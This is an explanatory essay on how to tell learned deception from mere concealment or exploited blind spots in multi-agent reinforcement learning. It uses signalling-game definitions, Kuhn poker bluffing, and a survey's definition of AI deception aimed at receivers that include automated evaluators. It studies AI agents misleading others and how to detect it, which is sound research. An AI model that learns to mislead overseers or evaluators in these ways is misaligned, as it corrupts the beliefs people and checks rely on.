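# Telling learned misdirection from the exploitation of partial observability in multi-agent reinforcement learning

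## What has to be told apart when players cannot see everything

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Often each agent observes only part of the environment's state, as a card player sees only one hand or a robot sees only what is in front of its camera. This is called partial observability. Agents that learn under these conditions often behave in ways that look deceptive to a person watching. An agent may have learned to mislead another because doing so earns more reward, or it may only be benefiting from what the other cannot see, or misleading it by accident. The difference matters in practice when agents can reward and punish one another. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews the risks of such arrangements and notes that to punish deceivers, an agent must be able to tell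 whether another's success came through deception.

### One episode, four explanations

In an invented game, a runner and a guard move on a grid nine squares wide and seven high, with an exit in each top corner. Only one exit is open in each episode. The runner starts in the middle of the bottom row and knows which exit is open. The guard starts in the middle of the top row and cannot see which exit is open. Both move one square per turn, and the runner wins if it reaches the open exit before the guard does.

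In this episode the east exit is open. The runner takes two steps west and then five up the board. The guard walks to the west exit and waits. The runner then takes six steps east and one more up, and gets out while the guard is still on its way back. The runner took fourteen steps, and the shortest route would have taken ten.

The detour looks like a feint, but two other explanations are possible. If most of the middle and east of the board is mud, and mud reduces the runner's reward, then a runner with no guard to avoid would also go west. Or the guard may see only the squares that touch its own. In that case it never had the runner in view and went west because its patrol starts there, and the runner exploited the gap this left.

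A runner that conceals its goal could produce the same walk. Suppose it starts with two steps west in half of all episodes and two steps east in the other half, whichever exit is open. Its first steps then don't reveal which exit is open, so the guard has to guess, and in this episode it guessed wrong. The remaining possibility is learned misdirection, in which the guard reads steps to the west as a sign that the west exit is open, and training reinforced the runner's steps to the west because the guard reads them that way.

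### The game in formal terms

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and its policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in its current situation. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Often the opponent is learning too. In self-play, an agent trains against its own policy, usually including older versions of it. In an asymmetric game like this one, the runner and the guard would train against each other.

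Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. With hidden information, self-play can instead cycle without converging and leave policies that a new opponent easily exploits. A feint may therefore be adapted to an earlier version of the guard and have no effect on the current one.

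The usual formal model is the partially observable stochastic game. In *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a probability for each possible starting state, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probabilities with which each joint action leads to a new state and new observations, and a reward function for each agent. At each step, every agent draws an action from its own policy, which takes as input only that agent's history of observations and actions. The environment then moves to a new state and gives each agent its own observation and reward. Each agent adds its latest action and observation to its history before the next step.

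On the grid, the state consists of the two players' positions, the location of the mud, and which exit is open. Only the runner observes which exit is open. The runner's reward might be 1 for escaping, minus a small penalty for each muddy square it crosses. This reward has no term for the guard's beliefs, so the runner can gain from misleading the guard only through the effect on where the guard walks.

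### What the guard believes

A belief, in this setting, is a probability distribution over the things an agent cannot see. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the players have no common belief. Each can hold a different one, and it has to cover the other players' future plans as well as the state of the board. Bayes's rule tells an agent how to revise a belief after an observation:

$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{step}) = \frac{P(\text{step} \mid \text{east})\,P(\text{east})}{P(\text{step} \mid \text{east})\,P(\text{east}) + P(\text{step} \mid \text{west})\,P(\text{west})}$$

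Suppose the guard initially gives each exit a probability of 0.5. It expects each of the runner's first two steps to go west with probability 0.8 if the runner is bound for the west exit and 0.2 if it is bound for the east exit. After one step west, the guard's probability for the east exit, which is the true one, is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2. After a second, it is about 0.06. The five steps up the board are equally likely for either exit, so they leave this probability unchanged.

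The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are the guard's listener model, meaning its assumptions about how a runner's movements depend on the runner's goal. These assumptions affect the guard's belief as much as the movements do. Suppose the same guard meets the concealing runner, which opens east or west on a coin toss. If the runner happens to open with two steps west, as in this episode, the guard's belief drops to 0.06. If it opens with two steps east, the belief rises to 0.94. Over many episodes with the east exit open, the belief averages 0.5, its starting value. Against a runner that always opens west when the east exit is open, the average is 0.06. A single wrong belief therefore proves little, and the belief has to be measured over many episodes.

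A runner can mislead a guard on average only if the guard's listener model is wrong or out of date. If the guard knew the runner's policy exactly and used it with Bayes's rule, single episodes could still mislead the guard, but its average probability for the true exit could never fall below its starting value.

Researchers on deceptive path planning study nearly this game. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses a model of an observer who expects the agent to look for the most efficient path to its goal. A parameter, α, sets how much inefficiency the observer allows for. As α approaches zero, the observer expects perfect efficiency, and a single step west on the invented grid would nearly rule out the east exit. The planner uses this model to predict what the observer will believe and chooses its path accordingly.

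Researchers distinguish two styles of deception, exaggeration and ambiguity. An agent that exaggerates heads for a decoy goal. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) gives each step a penalty of one plus the observer's probability for the true goal, minus its probability for the likeliest decoy. For the runner, that penalty is 1 at the start, 0.4 after one step west and about 0.12 after two. Minimising the penalty alone produces an agent that only deceives, so the planner must also reach the true goal, and the resulting paths pass close to the decoy on the way. An ambiguous agent keeps the observer's probabilities level for as long as it can. Over 500 simulated runs in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), ambiguous agents drifted towards the line equally far from the true and false goals before turning towards the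 true one.

Papers in this field tend to call both styles deceptive. But an ambiguous path is concealment if the observer began by thinking the goals equally likely, because it leaves that belief unchanged. If the observer began with good reason to favour the true goal, an ambiguous path that makes the goals seem equally likely moves its belief away from the truth, which counts as misdirection.

In all this work, a person wrote the observer's belief into the planner's objective, so we know why the path bends. Many of these methods also assume that the planner knows the observer in advance and meets it only once. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) drops both assumptions and lets the observer update its model after every episode, which is much closer to how two learners train together. The path of a runner that learned from wins and losses alone is harder to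 explain, because its objective doesn't include the observer's belief and its network need not store anything that looks like a probability.

### Cues and signals

Biologists have long faced a version of this problem, and their distinction between cues and signals is useful here. In *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) gives the example of an injured deer. A wolf can tell from the limp that the deer will be easy prey, but the deer does not limp in order to inform wolves, so the limp is a cue. By Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, which Smaldino quotes, a signal alters the behaviour of others and "evolved owing to that effect", and the receiver's response must also have evolved. *The Indexical Voice* describes the same contrast as one between information "given off" and information "given".

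Scott-Phillips's *The evolution of communication* uses the word "signal" only for cases where both the action and the reaction are designed for the purpose. Smit's *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (2016) presents the scheme as two yes-or-no questions, one about the action and one about the reaction. The behaviour is a cue if only the reaction is designed, and coercion if only the action is designed, with a push as the plainest example of coercion.

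These distinctions do not depend on genes. Smaldino points out that individual learning also selects behaviour by its consequences, and that the definition of a signal could in principle extend to learned signals. Reinforcement learning is selection of that kind. If a runner detours round mud and the guard has learned to read the detour, the detour is a cue, but it becomes a signal if training kept it because the guard reads it. If the guard is a fixed script that chases whatever moves nearest to it, a runner that exploits the script comes closer to coercion, because no selection shaped the guard's response and it is doubtful that the guard has beliefs to mislead.

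A behaviour can also move from one class to another. Smit describes the standard account of teeth-baring in dogs: bared teeth first happened to predict a bite, other animals learned to back off, and selection then turned the display into a threat. A runner's detour could change in the same way during training. It starts as a way round the mud, the guard learns to follow it, and later the runner keeps taking it because the guard follows. Videos of the detour from the start and end of training might look identical.

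The guard's success at reading the runner doesn't show that the runner's behavior is a signal either. In *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals*, van der Kooi, Reuvers and Spaethe (2023) conclude that a trait is not a signal merely because pollinators can learn it. Some flowers raise the carbon dioxide around them by up to 200 parts per million when they open, and pollinators can learn to use it to find nectar, although the gas is only a by-product of respiration. The researchers also note that bees can learn to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's.

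### Why scores and videos cannot decide

A high score, like a single win, doesn't show which of the four explanations is correct. The runner's reward for escaping is 1 under all of them, so a thousand escapes add up to a thousand whichever is true. A rising win rate shows that the policy got better at something, but that may be avoiding mud.

Video is worse in one respect, because people read a motive into what they see. All four policies can produce the fourteen-step walk, so viewers can't tell from watching it which one did. Many videos help a little more. If the guard nearly always goes west after the runner does, the two movements are related somehow, but the cause could be a layout that draws both players west.

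*AI Deception* (2025), a survey mostly about language models, faces the same problem with false statements. It distinguishes plain errors, errors that happen to benefit the system, and errors that the system consistently exploits. The signs it gives for exploitation are that the behaviour becomes more likely as its reward increases, recurs and strengthens in similar situations, and changes the receiver's beliefs and actions when an experimenter intervenes. Detecting any of these signs requires more than one episode, and detecting the last also requires an experiment.

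### Four questions

The same four questions apply whether the behaviour is a walk, a bet or a sentence. The sender is the agent whose behaviour another agent can observe, here the runner, and the listener is the agent that observes it.

1. Does the listener respond to the behaviour?
2. Do its beliefs move away from the truth?
3. Does the sender gain through that movement?
4. Would the sender behave otherwise if the listener did not respond?

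A counterfactual listener test can largely separate the first three. The experimenter replays the episode and changes only what the guard observes, for instance by showing it a runner that walks straight up the board. If the guard still goes west, the runner's original steps did not cause the move. If it stays put, they did, and the experimenter can compare the guard's beliefs and the runner's payoff with and without those steps. The payoff needs a separate check because fooling the guard may not help the runner. If the guard moves at half the runner's speed, for example, the runner may escape whatever the guard believes.

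The fourth question, about the runner's training history, is the hardest. Testing the trained runner against a guard that ignores it shows only whether the policy adapts during play. A policy that cannot adapt might keep feinting at such a guard because it learned to in training. Retraining the runner from scratch against a guard that never responds is a better test, though it takes more compute. If the runner still learns the detour, the guard's responses were not the reason for it.

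| Explanation | Guard responds to the runner | Beliefs move away from the truth | Runner gains through that | Detour depends on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap path | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Narrow view | No | No | No | No |
| Concealed goal | Yes, it would follow a clearer lead | Not on average | No | Yes |
| Learned misdirection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row is difficult because a runner that is only avoiding mud can still draw the guard west, leave it with a false belief and win because of that belief, even though training did not favour the detour for misleading the guard.

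Definitions of deception differ in which of these answers they require. The definition that *AI Deception* calls semantic, based on false statements, requires none of them and does not apply to a runner that never speaks. Functional deception, defined by misleading effects and the benefit that sustains them, requires the first three and, in stricter versions, something like the fourth. Intentional deception, in which the deceiver means to cause a false belief that it does not itself hold, depends on the second and fourth and does not require any gain. The mud-avoiding runner may therefore count as deceptive under a loose functional definition but not under an intentional one, even if everyone agrees about what happened on the board.

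## Signalling theory: when a signal misleads and when it only withholds

The two questions here are whether the guard's beliefs moved away from the truth and whether the runner gained through that movement. Philosophers, economists and biologists have studied both in much smaller games, where one player knows something and sends a signal, and the other acts on it. They disagree about the answers even in a game with three states and three actions, where every number is known.

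The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic signalling game in 1969. It begins with a random state of the world. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The listener, usually called the receiver, observes only the signal and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine each player's payoff. Economists call signals cheap talk if they affect payoffs only through the listener's response.

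*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes how simple reinforcement can give meaning to signals that start out with none. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls for the possible signals, and the listener has an urn for each signal, with balls for the possible actions. When a draw succeeds, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew. With two equally likely states, two signals, two actions and shared interests, this process ends in perfect communication with probability one.

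### Three types of female, three mating places

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis compare definitions of deception using a game they call Game 1. The game comes from Skyrms's book, and its players have partly conflicting interests. The sender is a female of an imagined species, and the state is her type. The listener is a male who chooses where to mate. The three types are equally common, and each cell gives her payoff first and his second.

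| | A1: dry land | A2: water | A3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2: amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3: aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best on the beach. The male would rather know which of the two he has met, because he gets 10 if he chooses correctly between land and water and only 8 on the beach. If the female is aquatic, both players want the water.

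In Signaling System 1.1, terrestrial and amphibious females send the signal M1, and aquatic females send M2. After M1, the male assigns a probability of 1/2 each to S1 and S2. His expected payoff is then 8 at the beach and 5 at each of the other places, so he goes to the beach. After M2, he goes to the water. Every female gets a payoff of 10.

Suppose the female is amphibious, so the true state is S2. Her signal raises the male's probability for the false state, S1, from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10, but would have got 2 if he had known her type.

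By Skyrms's definition this is deception. A signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. A misleading signal deceives if the sender sends it systematically, and the sender gains and the receiver loses as a result. Skyrms measures the gain and the loss against what the players would have got if the receiver had known the state for certain. Measured this way, the male loses 2 and the female gains 8.

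### Scoring the whole belief

But M1 also raised the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis compare it to a shell game in which a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did, and you have learned something. With three or more states, ruling out one false state always raises the probabilities of the others. Skyrms's test gives another odd result when S1 is true and the listener starts with even probabilities. A signal that raises S1 and S2 to 2/5 each and lowers S3 to 1/5 counts as misleading, and so does a second signal that restores the even split.

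The remedy is to score the whole belief. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the listener's probability for state $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 for the true state and 0 for the rest. When S2 is true, the male starts with an error of (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. After M1, his error falls to (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. His belief has moved closer to the truth, so the amphibious female has concealed which of two types she is without misleading him.

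Skyrms argued against Kant that universal deception could be stable, using a variant of Game 1 in which every signal rules something out. If ruling things out doesn't mislead, his example contains no deception.

In Signaling System 1.2, a terrestrial female sends M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9. An amphibious female does the reverse, and an aquatic one sends M3. M1 leaves the male with the belief (7/9, 2/9, 0). If the female is amphibious, his error, measured by the Brier score, rises from 0.67 to 1.21. Fallis and Lewis say this signal does mislead. Their argument doesn't depend on the Brier score, because (7/9, 2/9, 0) is clearly worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is no better than the starting belief on any measure they know of.

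Over many encounters, however, the sender who sometimes misleads leaves the male better informed on average than the sender who never does. An amphibious female sends M2 seven times in nine, and M2 raises the male's probability for S2, the true state, to 7/9. Averaged over all her signals, his probability for S2 is about 0.65, compared with 0.5 in System 1.1. A definition that judges single signals can therefore classify a policy differently from a test that averages beliefs over many episodes.

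### Gain compared with what?

Whether the amphibious female gains by sending M1 in System 1.2 depends on the baseline. She gets 10, which is 8 more than she would get if the male were fully informed, the baseline Skyrms uses. But the male goes to the beach after either signal, so she would also get 10 by sending M2.

The mixing keeps the male unsure, which amphibious females need because he goes to the beach only while he gives neither S1 nor S2 a probability above 0.8. If they never sent M1, he would give S2 a probability of 9/11 after M2 and take them to the water. But an even belief of (1/2, 1/2, 0) would serve them just as well, and System 1.1 produces that belief with no misleading signals, so the occasional error is a by-product of how they keep him unsure.

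Fallis and Lewis still count the signal as deceptive. System 1.2 is an equilibrium that gives the sender the maximum payoff, and many other equilibria of the game also contain misleading signals. This shows that such signals can persist, but it doesn't show that they earn the sender more reward because they mislead.

Their criticism of Skyrms's baseline is stronger. Their Game 2 has two equally likely states. When S2 is true, the signal M1 lowers the listener's probability for S2 from 1/2 to 1/3 and earns the sender 4. The sender would have earned 0 if the listener were fully informed, so by Skyrms's standard the sender benefits. Yet the signal M3, which leaves the listener's belief unchanged, would have earned 12. M1 also earns less than the sender's average payoff in that state, which is 4.5, so it becomes rarer under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which options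 that beat the average become more common. A policy examined halfway through training could likewise include a misleading signal that earns more than full disclosure but is becoming rarer.

Fallis and Lewis therefore define a deceptive signal as a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending. A signal is misleading if it makes the listener's beliefs less accurate. The benefit has to explain why the sender uses the signal, so that the listener's error is not an accident. Either an equilibrium or a payoff that makes the signal more common can provide that explanation. They don't require the listener to lose anything, because white lies can deceive without harming the listener and because the listener's loss doesn't explain why the sender uses the signal. They concede that they can't yet give necessary and sufficient conditions for either part of the definition.

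Their clearest example is Game 3, which has the same types and places but new payoffs and only two signals. Terrestrial females send M1, and the male takes them to dry land. Aquatic females send M2, and he takes them to the beach. An amphibious female gets 2 on the beach and 5 on land, so M1 spreads among amphibious females. Once they send it 2/7 of the time, the male believes that a female who sends M1 is terrestrial with probability 7/9 and amphibious with probability 2/9. His error is 1.21, as before. This time the amphibious female's gain depends on the error, because the male chooses dry land only while he thinks she is at least as likely to be terrestrial as amphibious.

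Of these examples, Game 3 comes closest to learned misdirection. By Skyrms's definition it isn't deception, because an amphibious female would have got 10 from a male who knew her type. M1 also stops misleading once every amphibious female sends it. The male's belief after M1 is then (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is more accurate than his starting belief, and he is indifferent between land and water. At that point M1 only withholds information, and someone who examined only the final policy couldn't tell that it had spread because it misled.

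### Definitions that drop the false belief

Some philosophers have tried to define deception without asking whether beliefs got worse. Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from the observation that deception stops working if it becomes too common. Fallis and Lewis turn his idea into a test of what would happen if the sender used a signal more often in a given state. If the listener would eventually do better to respond to the signal differently, that use of it undermines communication, and Godfrey-Smith counts it as deceptive.

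The test produces both false positives and false negatives. In System 1.2, an amphibious female who sends M2 moves the male towards the truth. The test still counts this informative signal as deceptive, because the male would do better to choose the water if amphibious females sent M2 more than 8/9 of the time. In Game 3, M1 spreads by misleading the male, but the test counts it as honest because it can spread to every amphibious female without giving him any reason to change his response.

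In *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter (2016) defines deception relative to a population of senders. The listener knows how senders behave on average but not how this particular sender behaves. The sender misuses a signal if knowing that sender's habits would lead the listener to assign a higher probability to the true state and a lower one to some false state. Deception is misuse that benefits the sender.

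Fallis and Lewis object that if all senders follow System 1.2, none departs from the average, so none can misuse a signal. They also construct a sender whose misuse is harmless. Given the population's use of M1, the signal moves the listener's probabilities for the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One unusual sender uses M1 only in S1 and S2. Its use of M1 in S1 is misuse because a listener who knew this sender's habits would give S1 a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/5. But the signal still makes the listener's belief more accurate, since it raises the probability of S1 from 1/3 to 2/5.

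McWhirter's approach suits one situation in self-play, where the listener has trained mostly against older versions of the sender. The listener has adapted to the average behaviour of those versions, and the newest version can exploit the difference. If every sender runs the same current policy, there can be no misuse.

### Sharing a narrow channel

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez makes a different argument against functional definitions, again using Game 1. He treats the sender and the listener as jointly building a channel that turns states into actions. Each wants little distortion, which he measures by rescaling payoffs so that the best is 0 and the worst is 1. Because their interests differ, no channel gives both zero distortion.

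In System 1.1, the sender's distortion is 0 and the listener's is 0.133. In a mirror-image equilibrium, where the male listener learns all he needs to know, the sender's distortion is 0.533 and the listener's is 0. A compromise halfway between them gives the sender 0.267 and the listener 0.067. In this compromise, terrestrial females reveal their type three times in ten and otherwise send a vague signal, M3. Amphibious females send M3 three times in ten and otherwise send M2, which aquatic females always send.

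A neutral designer might choose this arrangement as the fairest available. Yet when an amphibious female sends M3, the probability the male assigns to the truth falls from 0.33 to 0.3, and his Brier error rises from 0.67 to 0.98. She gets 10, whereas M2 would have given her 2. The signal therefore misleads by Skyrms's measure and by Fallis and Lewis's. Martínez concludes that single signals cannot establish manipulation, because each is only part of the channel. He adds that a listener can also manipulate, by refusing to take certain actions.

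His argument is a stronger objection to the word "manipulation" than to the claim that M3 misleads, since the male's belief does get worse. The compromise is also unstable, because only the two extreme arrangements are equilibria. An amphibious female who learned from her own rewards would send M3 more and more often. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a reply posted online, accepts that different interests lead agents to share different information, but maintains that one can still distinguish signals optimised to reflect the world from signals optimised to control another agent's decisions. Applying that distinction requires knowing what the optimisation rewarded, and one can't infer that from payoffs at a single moment.

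### Comparing a signal with the alternatives

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, changes the comparison itself. He asks whether another message would have left the listener with a better belief, whatever it believed beforehand. Let μ(·|m) be the listener's belief after message m. When the true state is θ, m is deceptive if there is another message n with μ(θ|n) > 0, a number p with 0 ≤ p < 1, and a distribution ρ that gives θ no probability, such that

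$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

In words, the belief after m is the belief after n diluted with something entirely false.

In System 1.2, an amphibious female who sends M1 deceives by this definition. M2 would have produced (2/9, 7/9, 0), and

$$\left(\tfrac79, \tfrac29, 0\right) = \tfrac27\left(\tfrac29, \tfrac79, 0\right) + \tfrac57\,(1, 0, 0)$$

In System 1.1 her only alternative is M2, which would convince the male that she is aquatic. M1 is not deceptive there, because M2 gives the true state no probability and so can't serve as the comparison. If she also had a spare signal that the male would take as proof that she is amphibious, M1 would be deceptive, because the belief it produces, (1/2, 1/2, 0), is half (0, 1, 0) and half (1, 0, 0), and she could have told him the truth instead.

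Sobel considered using the listener's prior belief as the baseline but decided against it, because a sender could then count as deceptive even when the listener ignores its messages, and outside equilibrium it might have no honest option. The drawback of his choice is that whether a message counts as deceptive can depend on messages nobody sends. A trained network will produce some response to a signal it has never received, but training never shaped that response, so comparing only with signals the sender actually uses is safer.

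He also separates deception from three things that people often confuse with it:

- **Lying** requires a message with an accepted meaning that excludes the true state. If M1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", an amphibious female who sends it tells the truth. If it means "terrestrial", she lies.
- **Damage** means that another message would have led the listener to an action that was better for it. M1 from an amphibious female does damage in both systems, because the signal for "aquatic" would have sent the male to the water, where he gets 10 instead of 8. A false signal would have served him better.
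- **Bluffing** is deception with a message that would not have been the sender's best choice if the listener had known the state. Cheap talk contains no bluffs in this sense, because a fully informed listener would ignore every message, and all would pay the same. A poker bet costs money, so it can be a bluff.

The difference between lying and deception is clearest in the cheap-talk model that Crawford and Sobel introduced. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants a higher action than the listener would choose if it knew the number. In equilibrium, the sender never reveals the exact number, but it can reveal an interval that contains it. Since free messages mean whatever the players take them to mean, one can relabel them so that the sender always tells the truth, though not the whole truth. Other relabellings make the same behaviour dishonest without changing the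 listener's beliefs or actions.

For each game, the table applies four of the definitions to M1 when it is sent while S2 is true. For Game 3, it uses the stage where amphibious females send M1 2/7 of the time.

| | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Godfrey-Smith | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1.1 | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Only if a spare signal would reveal S2 |
| System 1.2 | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
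| Game 2 | Deceptive | Not necessarily | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Game 3 | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

No two columns agree. Sobel's answer for Game 3 is surprising because M2 would have given the truth a higher probability, 5/12 instead of 2/9. But M1 correctly rules out that the female is aquatic and M2 does not, so neither belief is a weaker version of the other.

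### When the listener expects it

An old objection holds that a misleading signal stops misleading once listeners expect it. The standard example is the female *Photuris* firefly, which copies the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eats the males that respond. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* adds invented numbers to this example. A patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. When the first predator imitates the flash, the male becomes certain that a mate is there. After the males have adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. If a predator is there, the flash has therefore raised the probability the male assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 1/3.

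Fallis and Lewis at first accepted the consequence that the flash misled when the mimicry began but is merely sneaky at equilibrium. They later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

Bayes's rule shows how far the objection reaches. For a listener that knows the sender's policy,

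$$\frac{P(\theta \mid m)}{P(\theta)} = \frac{P(m \mid \theta)}{P(m)}$$

A signal lowers the probability of the true state exactly when it is sent less often in that state than overall. In the example, predators always flash, so a flash can't lower the probability of a predator. In System 1.2, an amphibious female sends M1 only 2/9 of the time, less than the overall rate of 1/3, so M1 misleads even a male who knows her policy perfectly.

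Whether a signal misleads also depends on how one divides up the states. A reader's comment under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* imagines a population that is 49% good and 51% evil, in which everyone tells the truth except for evil liars, who make up 2% of the population. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger, who is an evil liar, says yes. Your probability for "evil liar" moves towards the truth, from 2% to about 4%, but your probability for "evil" falls from 51% to about 4%. If you are deciding whether to trust the stranger, the probability for "evil" is the one that matters, so an experimenter should define the states by what the listener needs to know to act.

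Another comment shows that a signal may mislead even when it raises the probability of the truth. A searcher thinks an object is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two thirds of witnesses point towards it, and the rest, who are hostile, point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness points south, the searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the searcher walks south. The Brier error rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

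Several philosophers reply to the objection by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive the meaning from situations in which sender and listener have common interests. "Wolf" means wolf because villagers shout it when they see one, however often the boy shouts it for fun. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* derives the meaning from the nearest equilibrium at which each state has its own signal. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, derive it from the states that help to keep both sides using the signal, compared with how each would do without signalling. The firefly's flash benefits both sides only when it leads to a mate, so a predator's flash is false even if every male knows how likely a flash is to come from a predator.

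Skyrms and Barrett also simulated how lying might be learned. A sender and a listener first learned an alarm call for predators by adding balls to urns. The sender then gained a module that could give the alarm when no predator was present and there was a chance to steal food. These opportunities arose in a quarter of rounds, and a successful lie added two balls. After a million more rounds, the success rate for lying at those opportunities was 0.896, and the alarm usually kept its meaning. When opportunities were much more frequent, the lies eventually destroyed that meaning. Skyrms and Barrett built the option to lie into the module, so the simulation shows that reward can select lying, but not how a learner would come up with it.

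This listener went on learning while the sender lied. If the sender lies at every opportunity, a predator is present in two thirds of alarms. A listener that knows this should still lower its probability of "no predator" from 1/2 to 1/3 after a false alarm, so the lie works even when it is fully expected.

An account based on common interests does not apply to a game without any, such as two-player poker. A false message also need not mislead anyone. In Sobel's example, sellers inflate their claims and every buyer discounts them. Deciding whether an agent misled another therefore requires measuring what that listener came to believe, and a listener still in training may not have learned how likely a message is to be true.

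### A version for AI systems

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* adapts signalling theory to language models and other AI systems. A sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and takes an action. The signal is deceptive if the action actually or potentially benefits the sender, the action is a rational response to the belief within some model of limited rationality, and the belief does not match what the sender believes. In the survey's terms, sustained deception is a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that increases the sender's gains.

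The rationality condition excludes pushes and reflexes, as well as the guard that only runs a fixed script. The receiver can also be another AI system or an automated evaluator, so the definition applies to multi-agent training without changes.

The condition on belief is much looser than anything in the table. It compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, and a sender that observes the state nearly always knows more. In System 1.1, the amphibious female is certain of S2 and the male gives it 1/2, so their beliefs differ. His choice of the beach is rational, and she gains from it. Read literally, the definition makes M1 deceptive even though it brought the male closer to the truth. The survey seems to allow this, since it counts strategic silence and selective disclosure as possible deception. But its definition then can't separate misdirection from concealment without also testing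 whether the receiver would have been more accurate with no signal or a different one.

Comparing the two players' beliefs also requires deciding what the sender believes. For a game-playing agent, one can use the observations, which the experimenter controls. For a language model, there may be no such record. The survey's condition on gain has no baseline either, so the dispute over System 1.2 arises here too. The survey's separate signs of strategic behaviour help, especially the requirement that a signal become more likely as its reward increases. In System 1.2, M1 and M2 each earn an amphibious female 10, so she gains nothing extra by sending the one that misleads. In Game 3, M1 earns her 5 and M2 earns her 2, and she sends M1 more often as she learns.

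## Bluffing in three-card poker and in Stratego

In the signalling games above, signals were free and the players' interests partly overlapped. In two-player poker, a bet costs money, and whatever one player wins the other loses. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced the game to three cards so that he could work out every optimal strategy. This version is small enough that any claim about a bluff can be checked with simple arithmetic.

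### The rules and the solution

The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player pays an ante of one unit and draws a card, and neither sees the third card. The first player either bets one more unit or checks, which means passing without betting. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. After a check, the second player can either check or bet. If both players check, the higher card wins one unit. If the second player bets, the first player has to call or fold. When a player calls a bet, the higher card wins two units.

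A player should never call with the Jack or fold the King. Betting the Queen gains nothing, because an opponent with the Jack will fold and one with the King will call. The hard decisions are how often to bet the Jack, which is a bluff, bet the King, and call with the Queen.

Kuhn found that the first player has a family of optimal strategies. It can bet the Jack with any probability *a* from 0 to 1/3, provided it bets the King with probability 3*a*. It always checks the Queen, and if the second player then bets, it calls with probability *a* + 1/3. The second player has only one optimal strategy. It calls a bet with the Queen one time in three, bets the Jack one time in three after a check, and always bets or calls with the King.

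Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, give a formula for the first player's average payoff once both players have ruled out the obvious mistakes:

$$U = \tfrac16\big[\,j(1-3q) + c(3b-1) + k(q-b) - b\,\big]$$

Here *j* and *k* are the probabilities that the first player bets the Jack and the King, and *c* is the probability that it calls with the Queen. The second player calls with the Queen with probability *q* and bets the Jack with probability *b*. If *q* and *b* are both 1/3, every term except the last disappears, and the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, whatever the values of *j*, *k* and *c*.

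### Two strategies with the same score

Suppose the second player holds the Queen. Before anyone acts, the first player is equally likely to have the Jack or the King. At *a* = 1/3, the first player always bets the King and bets the Jack one time in three. After a bet, the Queen-holder's probability for the King is therefore

$$P(\text{King} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac34$$

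If the first player has the Jack, its bet moved this belief away from the truth, from 1/2 to 3/4. A check would have revealed the Jack, because this player never checks the King.

At *a* = 0, the first player checks every card. The Queen-holder learns nothing from a check, so its belief stays at 1/2. The first player can still profit from what its opponent can't see. If it checks the King and the opponent has the Jack, the opponent bets one time in three, and the first player calls and wins two units instead of one. Kuhn calls this use of the King underbidding. The Jack-holder has no false belief here, because it thinks the Queen and the King are equally likely, which is correct when the first player checks every card.

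The table compares the two strategies against the second player's optimal strategy.

| | Bluffing (*a* = 1/3) | Always checking (*a* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen-holder's belief in the King after a bet | 3/4 | No bets |
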